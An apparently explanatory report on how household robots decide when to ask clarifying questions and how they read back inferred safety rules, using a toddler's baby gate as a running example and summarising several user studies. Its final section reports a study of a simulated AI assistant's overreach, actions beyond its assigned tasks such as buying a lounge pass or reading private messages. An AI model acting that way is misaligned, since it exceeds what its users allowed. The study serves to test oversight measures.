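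The extra option is useful only if the VLM scores it fairly, and a VLM tends to favour whatever it is shown. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an instruction to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". If all ten proposed movements went to the right-hand hole, the VLM would choose that hole and miss the possibility that the user was left-handed. They reduced this bias by having the VLM list the instruction's possible meanings and how likely each was before scoring the movements. A home robot has the same problem when it receives the gate rule while facing the kitchen. The only gate in view matches the words perfectly, so the software will include the stair gate as a candidate only if it identifies which gates the family has before processing the image.

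The researchers tested the arm on putting a cup into one of two bins, with the threshold set for 85% reliability. They gave it 20 ambiguous instructions, such as "just put the cup away". An earlier method that never checked the VLM's confidence made a wrong or failed movement in 40% of these trials. With the threshold and questions, that fell to 10%. The arm completed the task in 65% of trials, up from 50%, and in the remaining 25% it correctly recognised that none of its movements was suitable.

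Failures fell from 40% to 10%, or from eight to two in 20 trials. The improvement is probably real, but with so few trials its size is only a rough estimate. After the team retrained the controller on human corrections, successes rose to 80%, but failures also rose, to four in 20.

More reasoning by the VLM did not reliably produce better questions. When it reasoned step by step about whether an instruction was ambiguous, it often found ambiguity where there was none, and in some tests the robot asked a question almost every time.

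### Limiting the number of questions per day

A designer can also cap the number of questions. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a household robot that helps the same person, or several people in turn, over multiple days. Every simulated hour, the robot sees someone begin an activity and either helps at once or asks first. It can ask about the person's general aim or about a specific object or task. Each question uses up part of a daily budget, and when none is left, the robot has to act on its best guess.

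The main version learns when to ask from rewards. It earns 1 point for acting correctly without a question and loses 1 point for acting wrongly when it should have asked. Each question carries a fixed penalty *c*, so a necessary question earns 1 − *c* and an unnecessary one loses *c*. In many simulations, this version asked often at first and less as it built up a history with the person. The versions that asked most often were not the most efficient, because some of their questions did little to improve the help that followed.

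Efficiency here has an exact meaning:

$$
U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}
$$

A robot that gets 80% of its tasks right without asking any questions scores 0.80. If it asks a question at every fourth step, it has to get every task right to reach the same score. That may be reasonable for chores, but the scoring formula gives a wrong guess about the stair gate the same weight as a wrong guess about where the socks go. A designer who used it to tune a safety system could end up with a robot that asks too few questions.

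Another version in the same study handles this better by asking when the estimated probability that a question is needed exceeds the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for an error. If the penalty for an error about the gate is 20 times that for a question, the robot asks when the probability is above 5%. If the penalty for an error about socks is only twice that for a question, it asks above 50%.

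A limit on routine questions makes sense because people tire of repeated prompts. But a robot that reaches its limit asking about laundry in the morning can't ask which gate the parent means in the afternoon, so questions about safety rules should probably not count towards the limit. If a designer insists on a single limit for all questions, a robot that has reached it needs a fallback safer than its best guess. For a keep-out rule, it can avoid both gates.

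### Wording a question so that the answer settles something

All of these triggers assume that a question produces a useful answer. In Derner's tests, the robot always asked, "Could you clarify exactly what you want me to do?" and the scripted answer always resolved the ambiguity. A real parent might just repeat the instruction by saying, "I told you, stay away from the baby gate."

In Derner, a question is also worth asking if the cost of asking, plus the expected cost of the decision after the answer, is lower than the cost of the best choice without asking. A question whose answer leaves the robot as uncertain as before only adds the cost of asking.

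Suppose the software gives a 70% probability that the parent means only the stair gate, 10% that they mean only the kitchen gate, and 20% that they mean both. Suppose also that the penalty is 20 for leaving a gate unprotected when the parent meant it, 3 for blocking a gate they didn't mean, and 1 for asking a question.

| What the robot does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Avoids the stair gate only | 6.3 |
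| Avoids both gates without asking | 2.4 |
| Asks, "Should I stay away from the baby gate?" | 3.4 |
| Asks, "Do you mean the gate by the stairs?" | 3.1 |
| Asks, "Do you mean the gate by the stairs, the one in the kitchen doorway, or both?" | 1.0 |

Asking the first question is worse than asking nothing, because the parent will say yes whichever gate they had in mind. The robot takes a penalty of 1 for asking and still has to avoid both gates, which adds a penalty of 2.4. "Is this right?" has the same problem if the parent can't tell what "this" refers to.

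A parent who means both gates would also say yes to the second question, even though it names a gate, so the robot still can't risk leaving the kitchen gate unprotected. Only the third question distinguishes between all the possibilities.

The figure of 1.0 depends on the parent answering correctly. A busy parent who means both gates might just say "the stairs". If that happened more than 35% of the time when they meant both, the robot would do better to avoid both gates without asking. Derner likewise warns that real replies can be partial, wrong or ambiguous.

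Yuan and colleagues instruct their VLM to ask one concise question that presents the available options. After the person replies, the VLM rewrites the original command to include the answer, and the system checks the new command from the beginning. If more than one option remains, the robot asks again.

This works only if the list is complete. KnowNo sets its threshold so that at least one acceptable option stays on the list, which is enough for a robot that needs only one reasonable action. Yuan and colleagues require every acceptable option to stay on the list, because a person may not think to mention one that the robot left out. A home robot should therefore take its list of gates from its map of the whole house, not the current camera image, and let the parent answer "neither".

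Questions about size need options too. If the robot asks, "How far away should I stay?", the parent has to pick a number, and most people have little idea what 0.7 metres looks like next to a gate. Too large a buffer would close the hallway, so the parent needs to decide whether the robot may still use it. The robot could ask, "Can I still pass through the hallway if I keep half a metre from the gate, or should I stay out of the hallway completely?", which the parent can answer without measuring anything.

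The robot may also be unsure what hours the rule covers, but asking about the gate, the distance and the times all at once would be too much for a six-word request. It should order its questions by the harm a wrong guess could do, starting with which gate the parent means, because a mistake there leaves the toddler unprotected. It can wait until evening to ask whether the rule applies at night, provided it treats the rule as always in force until then.

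### What the robot does while it waits

In the tests of CATWAY and PACT, a script or a simulated person answered every question immediately. Real parents may be on the phone or out of the room, and the robot has to do something until they answer.

When a robot is unsure which of two gates a keep-out rule covers, it can avoid both while it waits for an answer. Errands usually don't allow this kind of caution, because if the robot fetches two different baskets, at least one will be wrong. The robot can add both patches to the failure set and carry on with any work that doesn't take it near them. In the example, avoiding both gates permanently had a penalty of 2.4, mostly because it would needlessly close the kitchen doorway to the robot, but avoiding them for ten minutes is only a slight inconvenience. The robot should include this in the question: "I'll keep away from both until you tell me."

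The software has to be able to remove the extra patch after the parent answers. Santos and colleagues' update can only enlarge the failure set, so it would make a temporary precaution at the kitchen gate permanent.

Temporary patches can also trap the robot. If it is in the kitchen when the parent speaks, a patch across the doorway shuts it in, and it should park there and explain why. The case is harder when the robot is already beside the stair gate and the new patch covers the spot where it stands. In Santos and colleagues' late-command test, the filter steered the robot out of the forbidden area as fast as possible, which is a poor response when a toddler's arm is between the bars. Stopping, asking the question and then leaving slowly once the way is clear would probably be safer.

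If nobody answers, the robot should keep both patches and ask again when someone comes back. It shouldn't treat silence as agreement with its best guess, since the parent may not have heard the question.

### When the robot is confident and wrong

Every trigger described so far depends on a sign of doubt, such as a second plausible reading or a low score. The software sometimes misreads an instruction without producing any such sign.

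Derner's results show how common this can be. One of the small models, running without a reasoning step, classified 199 of the household test instructions as clear in all ten votes, and 38 of those classifications were wrong, for an accuracy of 81%. A few of the 38 may reflect debatable labels rather than model errors, but a robot that trusted unanimous votes would have acted on all of them without asking a question. In the factory and delivery tests, the same model's 42 unanimous "clear" classifications were all correct. A robot could not have detected this difference in accuracy from the votes alone.

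It is also unclear whether the robot should have asked about all 199. Derner estimates that doing so would have saved 0.116 per instruction, but the 95% interval runs from −0.152 to 0.366, so asking could instead have produced a net loss.

Yuan and colleagues' robot arm also made mistakes after asking questions. It made a wrong or failed movement in one of 20 trials with straightforward instructions and two of 20 with ambiguous ones. In simulation, the counts were two and four. The study counts misunderstandings and clumsy movements together, so some of these mistakes may have been clumsy movements.

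In the family's house, this could happen if the parents put up the stair gate yesterday and the robot's map still shows only the kitchen gate. When a parent says, "Stay away from the baby gate," the software matches the words to the kitchen gate with high confidence and draws a patch across the kitchen doorway. A stricter threshold wouldn't produce a question, because the map contains no second gate to ask about. Without a question, the parent may assume that the robot has understood. The robot has to show the parent which gate it chose, even when it has nothing to ask, so that the parent can catch this error.

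## Reading the constraint back, and how often people notice that it is wrong

Suppose the robot's map doesn't yet show the new stair gate, so the robot marks the kitchen gate instead and replies, "I will stay half a metre from the baby gate." The parent hears their own words with a sensible number added, and agrees. The robot would have given the same reply if it had marked the stair gate, so the parent could not have noticed the mistake from the reply.

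A read-back presents the constraint that the robot inferred, in words, on a map or as a previewed motion, so that a person can check it. It can reveal an error only if it would have looked or sounded different had the robot got the rule right. The person then has to notice the difference and act on it. The catch rate, which is the share of wrong constraints that people reject or correct, is therefore roughly

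$$
\text{catch rate} = P(\text{error is visible}) \times P(\text{person rejects} \mid \text{error is visible})
$$

Suppose a quarter of the robot's errors involve the wrong gate, and a spoken read-back reveals none of them. A parent who catches four in five of the other errors catches 60% of all errors, and even a perfectly attentive parent would catch only 75%.

People also reject correct constraints or make them worse. The share of wrong constraints they catch means little without the share of correct ones they reject, since someone who rejected every constraint would catch every error.

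A designer can accidentally hide all errors from the parent by having a language model compose the read-back from the parent's original sentence. The read-back will then match that sentence whatever the constraint record contains. The software has to generate the read-back from what the safety filter will enforce.

### What each form of read-back can reveal

The entries in this table follow from what each form displays, not from experiments.

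| Form | Wrong rule | Wrong object | Wrong extent | Wrong scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | yes | only if it gives the object's location | gives the distance, not its effect | only if it states the scope |
| Formula or decision tree | yes, to a trained reader | no | rarely | yes, to a trained reader |
| Region on a map | only with a label | yes | yes | no |
| Region on a camera image | only with a label | yes, if the surroundings are in view | partly | no |
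| Previewed path | partly | only if the route passes the object | partly | no |
| Contrasting examples | yes, with the right example | yes, with the right example | yes, with the right example | yes, with the right example |

A fuller sentence would have exposed the mistake about the gate: "I'll keep half a metre from the gate in the kitchen doorway, at all times and during every task." It gives the location and the scope, both of which the software supplied. It could also state an effect, such as "so I won't be able to go into the kitchen", which a parent can judge more easily than half a metre. The sentence still depends on correct place names. If the robot's map labels the foot of the stairs as "kitchen", the parent will hear about the wrong gate even though the robot has marked the right one.

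A formula such as "always not near(baby_gate)" uses the same name for both gates, so it hides the error just as the short sentence did. A decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to a verdict, has the same weakness. Its questions might be whether the toddler is awake and then whether the robot is near the gate. They make the scope easy to follow, but they would be the same for either gate.

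A map solves this problem well. The parent sees a patch across the kitchen doorway and nothing at the stairs, and can tell that something is missing even though the robot has no stair gate on record. The map also shows whether a patch closes the hallway, provided it marks all the floor that the robot's whole body will avoid, not just the floor its centre will avoid. But a keep-out rule and a speed limit could produce identical patches, so the map needs a label. It also can't show that a rule applies only in the daytime unless the designer adds a caption or a clock. And if the family moves a gate, the old patch will still match the old map, so the parent won't be able to tell from the map that the patch is out of date.

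People recognise their own belongings in a camera image, so a patch around the fireguard would look wrong at once, but a close-up of white bars might be either gate. Perspective makes half a metre of floor hard to judge, and furniture hides some of it. The image should show the final patch, including the buffer, and not just the pixels the VLM marked. A phone or an augmented-reality headset can draw that patch over the real floor at full size, but the parent has to be in the room to see it.

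Previewed paths can also mislead. If the next laundry trip runs from the sofa to the utility room and never comes near the stairs, the preview will look fine whether or not the robot has a gate rule. Feng and colleagues' "beneath" rules were a weak test for the same reason. A useful preview would take the robot past the stair gate and show its route with and without the new rule. If the two routes are the same, the rule has no effect there, and the parent has a reason to ask why.

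### Examples on either side of the line

Mandel and colleagues' rule builder had a button that showed one situation that a rule allowed and one that it excluded. The robot could give similar contrasting examples by pointing to a spot at the foot of the stairs and telling the parent, "I may stop here," then pointing to a spot by the kitchen door and adding, "but not here." The parent would see the error without having to read a map or interpret a distance. Another pair could compare the stair gate at noon and at night, which a drawing of a single patch cannot do.

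The examples have to be spots that would be classified differently under the likely misreadings. A spot in the middle of the living room is open floor under every interpretation of the gate rule, so it can't reveal a misreading. To check how far the patch extends, the software would choose spots just inside and just outside its edge.

If it turns the examples into questions, it can also narrow down a distance that the parent never stated. Suppose the right buffer lies somewhere between 0.1 and 1.3 metres, and the robot asks each time whether it may stop at the midpoint of the remaining range. After *n* answers the uncertainty is

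$$
\frac{1.3 - 0.1}{2^n}
$$

so three answers leave a range of 0.15 metres. The calculation assumes that the parent's answers are consistent, which may be optimistic for distances of a few centimetres.

*Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) combines marked areas with preference learning, in which software infers what people want from their choices between options. Participants created traffic rules for a robot on a site with loading docks, storage, an assembly line and areas with many pedestrians, then refined the rules through preference learning. Because the participants started with their own rules, the study bears more on finding out what people want than on whether they would notice that a robot had misunderstood them.

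### How well people judge a formal rule

Only indirect evidence is available on whether people notice an error when a constraint is read back to them. A limited literature search found no study that measured how often people catch wrongly inferred semantic constraints on a physical robot, though one may exist. In the closest experiments, people checked formal rules for a game, or plans for simulated robots, software agents and writing tasks.

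*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested formal rules. The title refers to signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic that can include measurements and time windows. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers claiming that such logic is easy for people to interpret, but none that had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

Their own experiment had 62 participants, some of whom knew formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. Each case combined a starting position with a specification, a set of constraints on blue's movements. Participants could answer that the specification was valid because every plan that satisfied it would win, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because it allowed a plan that lost. A household equivalent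 of a specification that allows a loss would be a gate rule that the robot could obey while still coming within reach of the toddler.

The average participant got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. Answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, more than the average participant scored, because half of the specifications were valid.

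Participants mostly erred in the dangerous direction, by judging a specification valid when it allowed a loss. They gave significantly more right than wrong answers about valid specifications, but significantly more wrong than right answers about specifications that allowed a loss. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. A parent could make the same mistake by picturing the robot passing the gate at a comfortable distance, without considering whether the rule also lets it pass much closer.

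Participants were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so if a robot asked "Are you sure?", a "yes" would be weak evidence that the person was right. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods tended to score better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

Participants saw each specification as a raw formula, as indented text with English words in place of the symbols, or as a decision tree. They tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on how often they were right, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem. The length and complexity of the specifications had no significant effect either, though all of them were fairly short.

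### What the 45% means for a spoken household rule

The figure doesn't transfer directly to a parent checking a gate rule, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply it to real-world robot checks. Their participants had to work out whether somebody else's constraints would win an unfamiliar game, which meant considering every plan the constraints allowed and checking that blue both stayed safe and got the flag home. A parent already knows what they meant, and may only have to see that the patch is at the wrong gate. The specifications also contained 17 to 49 symbols, while the gate rule has one object and one restriction. The text version kept the structure of the formula, so it was harder to read than "I'll keep half a metre from the gate in the kitchen doorway."

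In other ways the participants had an easier task. The screen showed everything they needed to find the right answer, whereas a parent who reads "keep out, baby gate, 0.5 m" lacks the one fact needed to tell whether the constraint is wrong. The researchers also paid participants for each correct answer, and participants did not have to check the answers while doing something else, such as cooking dinner.

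The affirmation bias seems more likely to carry over than the exact score. Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula in linear temporal logic. Those participants did better overall, but they still had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. The comparison is loose because they had training and only two answers to choose from, but their better performance is compatible with the idea that one concrete path is easier to judge than all the paths a rule permits.

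Siu and colleagues propose asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that they can't just approve the one they are shown. The robot could show two maps side by side, one with the patch at the stair gate and one with it at the kitchen gate, and ask which is right. This works only if the software can produce the correct alternative, which it could not do while its map lacked the stair gate. The researchers also suggest showing examples of the resulting behaviour next to the rule. They did not test either idea in the experiment.

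### People trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones

People checking a robot's rule may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The clearest figures come from software agents. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant, running on GPT-3.5, for six everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each task, and three of the six plans had flaws.

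Two groups, 127 people in total, could not edit the plans. They said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. The ranges below cover both groups.

| Task | Plan | Share who distrusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and sell currency | flawed | 11–20% |
| Repay a credit card | flawed | 11–21% |
| Book a television repair | flawed | 3–10% |
| Set and change alarms | correct | 3–6% |
| Book return flights | correct | 13–16% |
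| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 19% |

Averaged over the tasks, people distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the correct ones, so their answers did not help tell flawed plans from correct ones. If a family checked a robot's rules this poorly, an approved rule would be as likely to be wrong as an unchecked one.

A flawed plan could still succeed, which complicates these figures. The credit-card plan led to the correct result in 78% of runs without user involvement, so trusting it was often reasonable. The currency task is a cleaner test because every run with the unedited plan failed. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into a single step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it missed a transaction. At least 80% of each group still trusted the plan.

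Their mistake was partly understandable, because the plan did mention both transactions. A tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but users had to remember it to see the problem. A constraint record whose text matches the request can similarly mislead a parent.

A newer model than GPT-3.5 would probably write fewer flawed plans, but people would not necessarily find the remaining flaws any easier to spot.

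### Letting people edit the plan

The other 121 participants could change, add, delete or split steps, and 104 of them edited at least one plan. This helped a little with the currency task, where average plan quality rose from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 on a five-point scale and the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%.

But people also made correct plans worse by editing them, which is in effect a false rejection. The three correct plans started with the full five points and ended with averages between 4.3 and 4.8. For the alarm task, the success rate was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it. A parent who can drag the edge of a patch on a map might likewise shrink a correct region to let the robot through, without noticing that the toddler can now reach the robot. The robot should therefore read the edited region back too.

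He and colleagues also had some participants approve each action as the assistant carried out the plan. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out. Participants who approved each action got a correct result in 22% to 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% when the plan ran automatically. Watching let some people catch an error that arose only during execution, though most still missed it. For the same reason, a parent who has approved a patch on the map should also watch the robot's first trip past the gate.

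### Short robot plans with a checkable answer

People can do much better than this when they can see the answer. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people each judged eight written plans for a simulated robot that carried balls between rooms with two grippers. A conventional planning program wrote two of the plans, both correct. Three versions of a planner that used GPT-4o wrote the other six, two each, and half of those six were wrong.

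Participants made the right decision about 88% of the conventional program's plans and 76% of those from the basic GPT-4o version. The second figure mixes accepting a correct plan with rejecting a wrong one, so it isn't a catch rate. But it puts a limit on the catch rate. If *a* is the share of people who accepted the correct plan and *c* the share who rejected the wrong one, then

$$
a + c = 2 \times 0.76 = 1.52
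$$

Since *a* can't exceed 1, people caught at least 52% of the wrong plans. If they accepted GPT-4o's correct plans as often as the conventional program's, they caught about 64%. With 30 people and one wrong plan each, that is only a rough estimate.

The task probably explains some of the difference from the assistant study. Participants could follow each ball from room to room and see whether it ended up in the right place. A parent can make a similar check with a map that shows both the stairs and the kitchen, but not with a sentence that mentions only "the baby gate".

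One GPT-4o version came with an explanation that told people whether the plan was correct, for example that it was wrong because the robot had failed to move a ball. Accuracy rose significantly to 88%, but these people saw the answer before they decided, whereas people who used the basic version saw it afterwards. The result mainly shows that most people follow a correct verdict, and even then they got 12% of the decisions wrong. A home robot can't offer such a verdict, because its software has no way to check which gate the parent meant.

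Another version let people choose a line from which GPT-4o should rewrite the plan. Accuracy was 69%, slightly lower than with the basic version, while trust was slightly higher, at 4.45 compared with 3.85 on a seven-point scale. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed that revising the plan had corrected it, although the same model wrote both versions. A parent who objects to a patch could make the same mistake if the robot redraws it slightly but leaves it at the wrong gate.

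### Questions that make people look harder

If people approve plans too readily, a designer can make them think first by adding cognitive forcing functions, which are steps they must complete before continuing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested these on AI-written plans for writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews.

The 214 participants each reviewed five plans and the resulting drafts. Three of the plans contained a planted error, either an incorrect step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. One group only had to click "Proceed". A second had to pick a step the AI had written and identify the assumptions behind it. A third, the what-if group, chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. The fourth answered both kinds of question.

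In the raw results, the group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often and the what-if group accepted it most often, a significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't establish that either question works better than no question.

The result is harder to interpret because a second analysis reversed the order of the groups in the raw data. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks estimated accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for those who answered both questions, 52% for those asked no question and 58% for the what-if group. The paper nevertheless describes the two analyses as consistent.

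A coding mistake could explain the reversal. The model also reverses a second pattern, because it estimates that people were more accurate on the plans with errors, while in the raw data they were less accurate on those plans. If the model counted wrong answers instead of right ones, accuracy in the assumptions group would be 67%, and all four groups would rank in the same order as in the raw data. The paper doesn't mention such a mistake, and until this is resolved, the benefit of asking about assumptions remains uncertain.

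The idea still has some appeal for the gate rule. In a separate set of interviews with 12 people, one participant skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. The question about assumptions prompted them to return to a particular step, where they realised that the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have. A robot could make this easier by tracking which entries in the constraint record came from the parent and which from the software. It could then tell the parent, "You didn't say which gate, how far or when. I've assumed the kitchen gate, half a metre and always."

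How much people like a question is a poor guide to whether it helps. Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but asking both didn't significantly reduce their acceptance of flawed plans. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the steps that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating. A designer who chooses the read-back that families prefer could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

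### Separating strict rules from preferences

All of the read-backs so far treat a rule as something the robot must obey, but people also state preferences, such as "try to keep off the rug", which are less strict than "stay away from the baby gate". *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a software planner that lets users mark which rules are requirements and which are preferences. An earlier version had a slider for how strictly to enforce each rule, but users found it difficult to choose a value or predict its effect.

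In U-Define, a hard rule must hold without exception. One language model translates it into temporal logic, and another converts the formula into the format of a model checker, a program that searches every state of a plan for violations. The software then translates the rule back into plain English. The user either accepts this translation or deletes the rule and enters it again.

Soft rules are preferences, and the system does not translate them. After the planner has written three candidate plans, another language model rates each one out of five stars for how well it meets the soft rules and explains the rating. The system lists any hard rules that each plan breaks and ranks the plans with the fewest broken hard rules first.

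Twelve people used U-Define to plan a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party, and each tried four versions. They found the full version significantly more useful and satisfying than the version with neither type of rule or the version with only hard rules. These opinions are about software plans and don't measure how often anyone rejected a bad translation.

The translations did contain errors. Lee and colleagues compared 36 of the participants' hard rules with formulas that a researcher had written by hand, and found an average similarity of 83%. This figure measures how many characters differ between two formulas, so it doesn't mean that 83% of the rules were right. One participant's rule required that somebody give the cook a snack during the cooking. The correct formula was

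$$
\mathbf{F}\,(\text{cooking active} \land \text{snack given})
$$

where **F** means "at some point". The software produced only

$$
\mathbf{F}\,(\text{snack given})
$$

which a snack the next morning would satisfy. This is a scope error, and it would be easy to miss in a plain-English read-back such as "At some point, the cook gets a snack." If the software dropped "while the toddler is awake" from a gate rule, the shorter sentence would sound just as reasonable. The model that writes the English version could also smooth over an error in the formula, and then the user would approve a rule that differs from the one the checker applies.

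Some participants tested a rule more directly by switching it on and off to see how the plan changed. One of them wanted a formal portrait session in the middle of the wedding, and saw that only the version with the rule consistently checked for it. A parent could test a stair gate rule the same way, by previewing the robot's route past the stairs with the rule on and off. If the preview doesn't change, the rule isn't protecting that gate.

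The star ratings were less useful as a check. One participant received a five-star plan that broke some of the hard rules, and wondered whether the system knew. If a robot reports a score for how well it kept off the rug, that score should not distract from a violation at the gate.

For a robot, the safety filter could enforce the hard rules, while the nominal policy weighs the soft ones against the length of the trip. The read-back should show whether the software recorded a rule as hard or soft. If it recorded a gate rule as soft, the rule would look correct on a map, but the robot could still drive through the patch to save time.

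Users also judged failures of hard rules much more severely. Six of the 12 were frustrated when the software misinterpreted a hard rule or the checker overlooked a violation, and one said that a single rule the checker kept missing was a "deal breaker". They had assumed that the system would enforce anything they marked as hard. A parent who marks the gate rule as hard may likewise watch the robot less closely, although the label doesn't correct a patch that is in the kitchen instead of on the stairs.

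## What confirmation costs the user

Checking one constraint on a map takes a few seconds, but a robot that infers constraints from its surroundings may give the parent dozens to check. Suppose it tours six rooms and infers 12 constraints in each, such as keeping off a rug or slowing down near the sofa. At ten seconds each, the parent needs 12 minutes to check all 72. If 5% are wrong, fewer than four need correcting.

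The parent won't catch all of those. At a catch rate of 60%, the 12 minutes would turn up about two errors, or one for every five and a half minutes of checking. The parent could also spoil some of the 68 correct constraints. If *e* is the share of constraints that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the rate of false rejections, checking fixes more constraints than it spoils only if

$$
e\,c > (1 - e)\,f
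$$

When *e* is 5% and *c* is 60%, checking fixes more constraints than it spoils only if *f* is below about 3.2%. A parent who wrongly changed one in 20 correct constraints would spoil three or four and fix about two. The check could still be worthwhile if the errors the parent fixed were more serious than the ones they introduced, since an unprotected stair gate is worse than a needless detour around a rug.

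Users spend less time finding each error when the robot makes more of them. Only 60% of the rules that Brunke and colleagues' language model proposed belonged on the list. At that rate, 29 of the 72 constraints would be wrong, and the parent would catch one every 42 seconds on average. As robots get better at inferring rules, users will spend more time finding each error.

### Costs that a stopwatch misses

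The 12-minute figure doesn't measure how many times the robot has to fetch the parent. Every prompt also requires a decision and some physical action, which may be trivial for one person and exhausting for another.

A question can also slow down whatever the person was doing and cause mistakes in it. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) set up an experiment to measure these effects. Participants had to memorise material while they moved between writing stations, and a robot that fetched the right pen could ask where they were going. The researchers could then check whether a question affected the memory task, which timing the answer would not have shown.

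Researchers usually measure mental effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. It measures how hard the work felt, so a parent who approved all 72 constraints without reading them might report a very low workload.

Loss of attention is the hardest burden to measure. If 60 dull prompts leave the parent inattentive, the 61st will take no longer to answer than the others, but the parent may approve a patch at the wrong gate.

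### Ten people with paralysis and an assistive robot

The most relevant robotics evidence on user effort comes from people who can find answering questions physically tiring. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, who watched videos of a mobile robot fetching items in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. The robot drove itself, but a person controlled its arm remotely so that every video showed competent handling.

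Each participant then used three methods, in varying order, to tell the researchers how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how far away it should stay.

| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Pairwise comparison | chose the better of two configurations, over and over | stopped at 30 min |
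| Natural language | watched the task in phases and commented freely | 6 min 16 s |

The pairwise method needed 153 comparisons, and participants had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. At that pace, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. The number of pairs among *m* configurations is *m*(*m* − 1)/2, so doubling the configurations roughly quadruples the work.

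Natural language scored better than pairwise comparison on every NASA-TLX scale. Participants took two minutes longer to comment freely than to answer the questionnaire, but they rated commenting as less mentally and physically demanding and their own performance as better. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for commenting, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one participant who had just finished the tiring pairwise comparisons. They call the reduction in workload significant but report no statistical test for it, and with ten participants, the small differences from the questionnaire could easily be due to chance.

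The reported times and workload scores cover the effort of stating preferences, but not the participants' review of the policies that the software made from their comments. A family that speaks its rules may therefore save effort at the start but still face the 12 minutes of checking.

### What the safety checks in that study covered

Language models turned each person's comments into decision trees, one for each setting. A tree might set a medium distance by default and a larger one when the robot approaches from the person's weaker side. The software generated ten candidate sets, and a different language model scored their structure. The criteria included whether each question tested a single condition and whether every branch ended in a permitted setting. If no candidate had a perfect score, the system stopped for human review.

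Shankar and colleagues tested this automated check by planting structural faults in 360 policies, which the model scored with 97% accuracy. Two experts also found all 42 of the software's inferred preferences in the finished trees. But the scoring model had instructions to ignore whether the preferences made clinical sense, so a well-formed tree could pass and still keep the robot on the wrong side of the wheelchair.

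Three occupational therapists made that judgement, and they rated the policies favourably for safety and for how well they matched the participants' comments. Their ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale in 90% of cases. This figure only measures agreement, and the therapists could all have missed the same problem. Participants also tended to rate their own policies as appropriate, but nobody showed them a deliberately wrong one, so the study doesn't measure how often they would notice a wrong policy.

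### Asking during a task or afterwards

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the timing of a robot's questions about a household can change which burdens people feel without changing the total very much. Eighteen people tidied a simulated home while wearing smart glasses that shared their view with a robot. The robot needed to learn facts such as whose mug was whose. Participants taught it on their own initiative, answered its questions during the task, or answered them afterwards.

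Overall workload did not differ significantly between the three methods. When the robot asked the questions, people spent less effort working out what information it still needed. They reported less need to reconstruct the situation when it asked during the task than when it waited until the end, because the object was still in front of them. Some found the questions during the task disruptive, but 11 of the 18 participants ranked this method first.

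A mistake about a mug does little harm, so the preference may not hold for safety rules. The finding about context probably matters more to the family. A parent in the hallway can see whether half a metre from the gate leaves enough room, but one who gets the question on a phone at work has to imagine it.

People may also find it easier to respond to a specific request than to write one. In an online study of robot failures in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), one group of participants spent a median of 21 minutes writing six requests. Participants who acted on finished requests completed their whole session in a median of 11 minutes. The two groups did different work, so the difference doesn't measure how much time a robot would save by proposing rules for a parent to check.

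### Fewer prompts but weaker protection

One way to reduce prompts is to let people set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with software agents, not robots. In the experiment, 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

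One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a language model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group first wrote four standing rules on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
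|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

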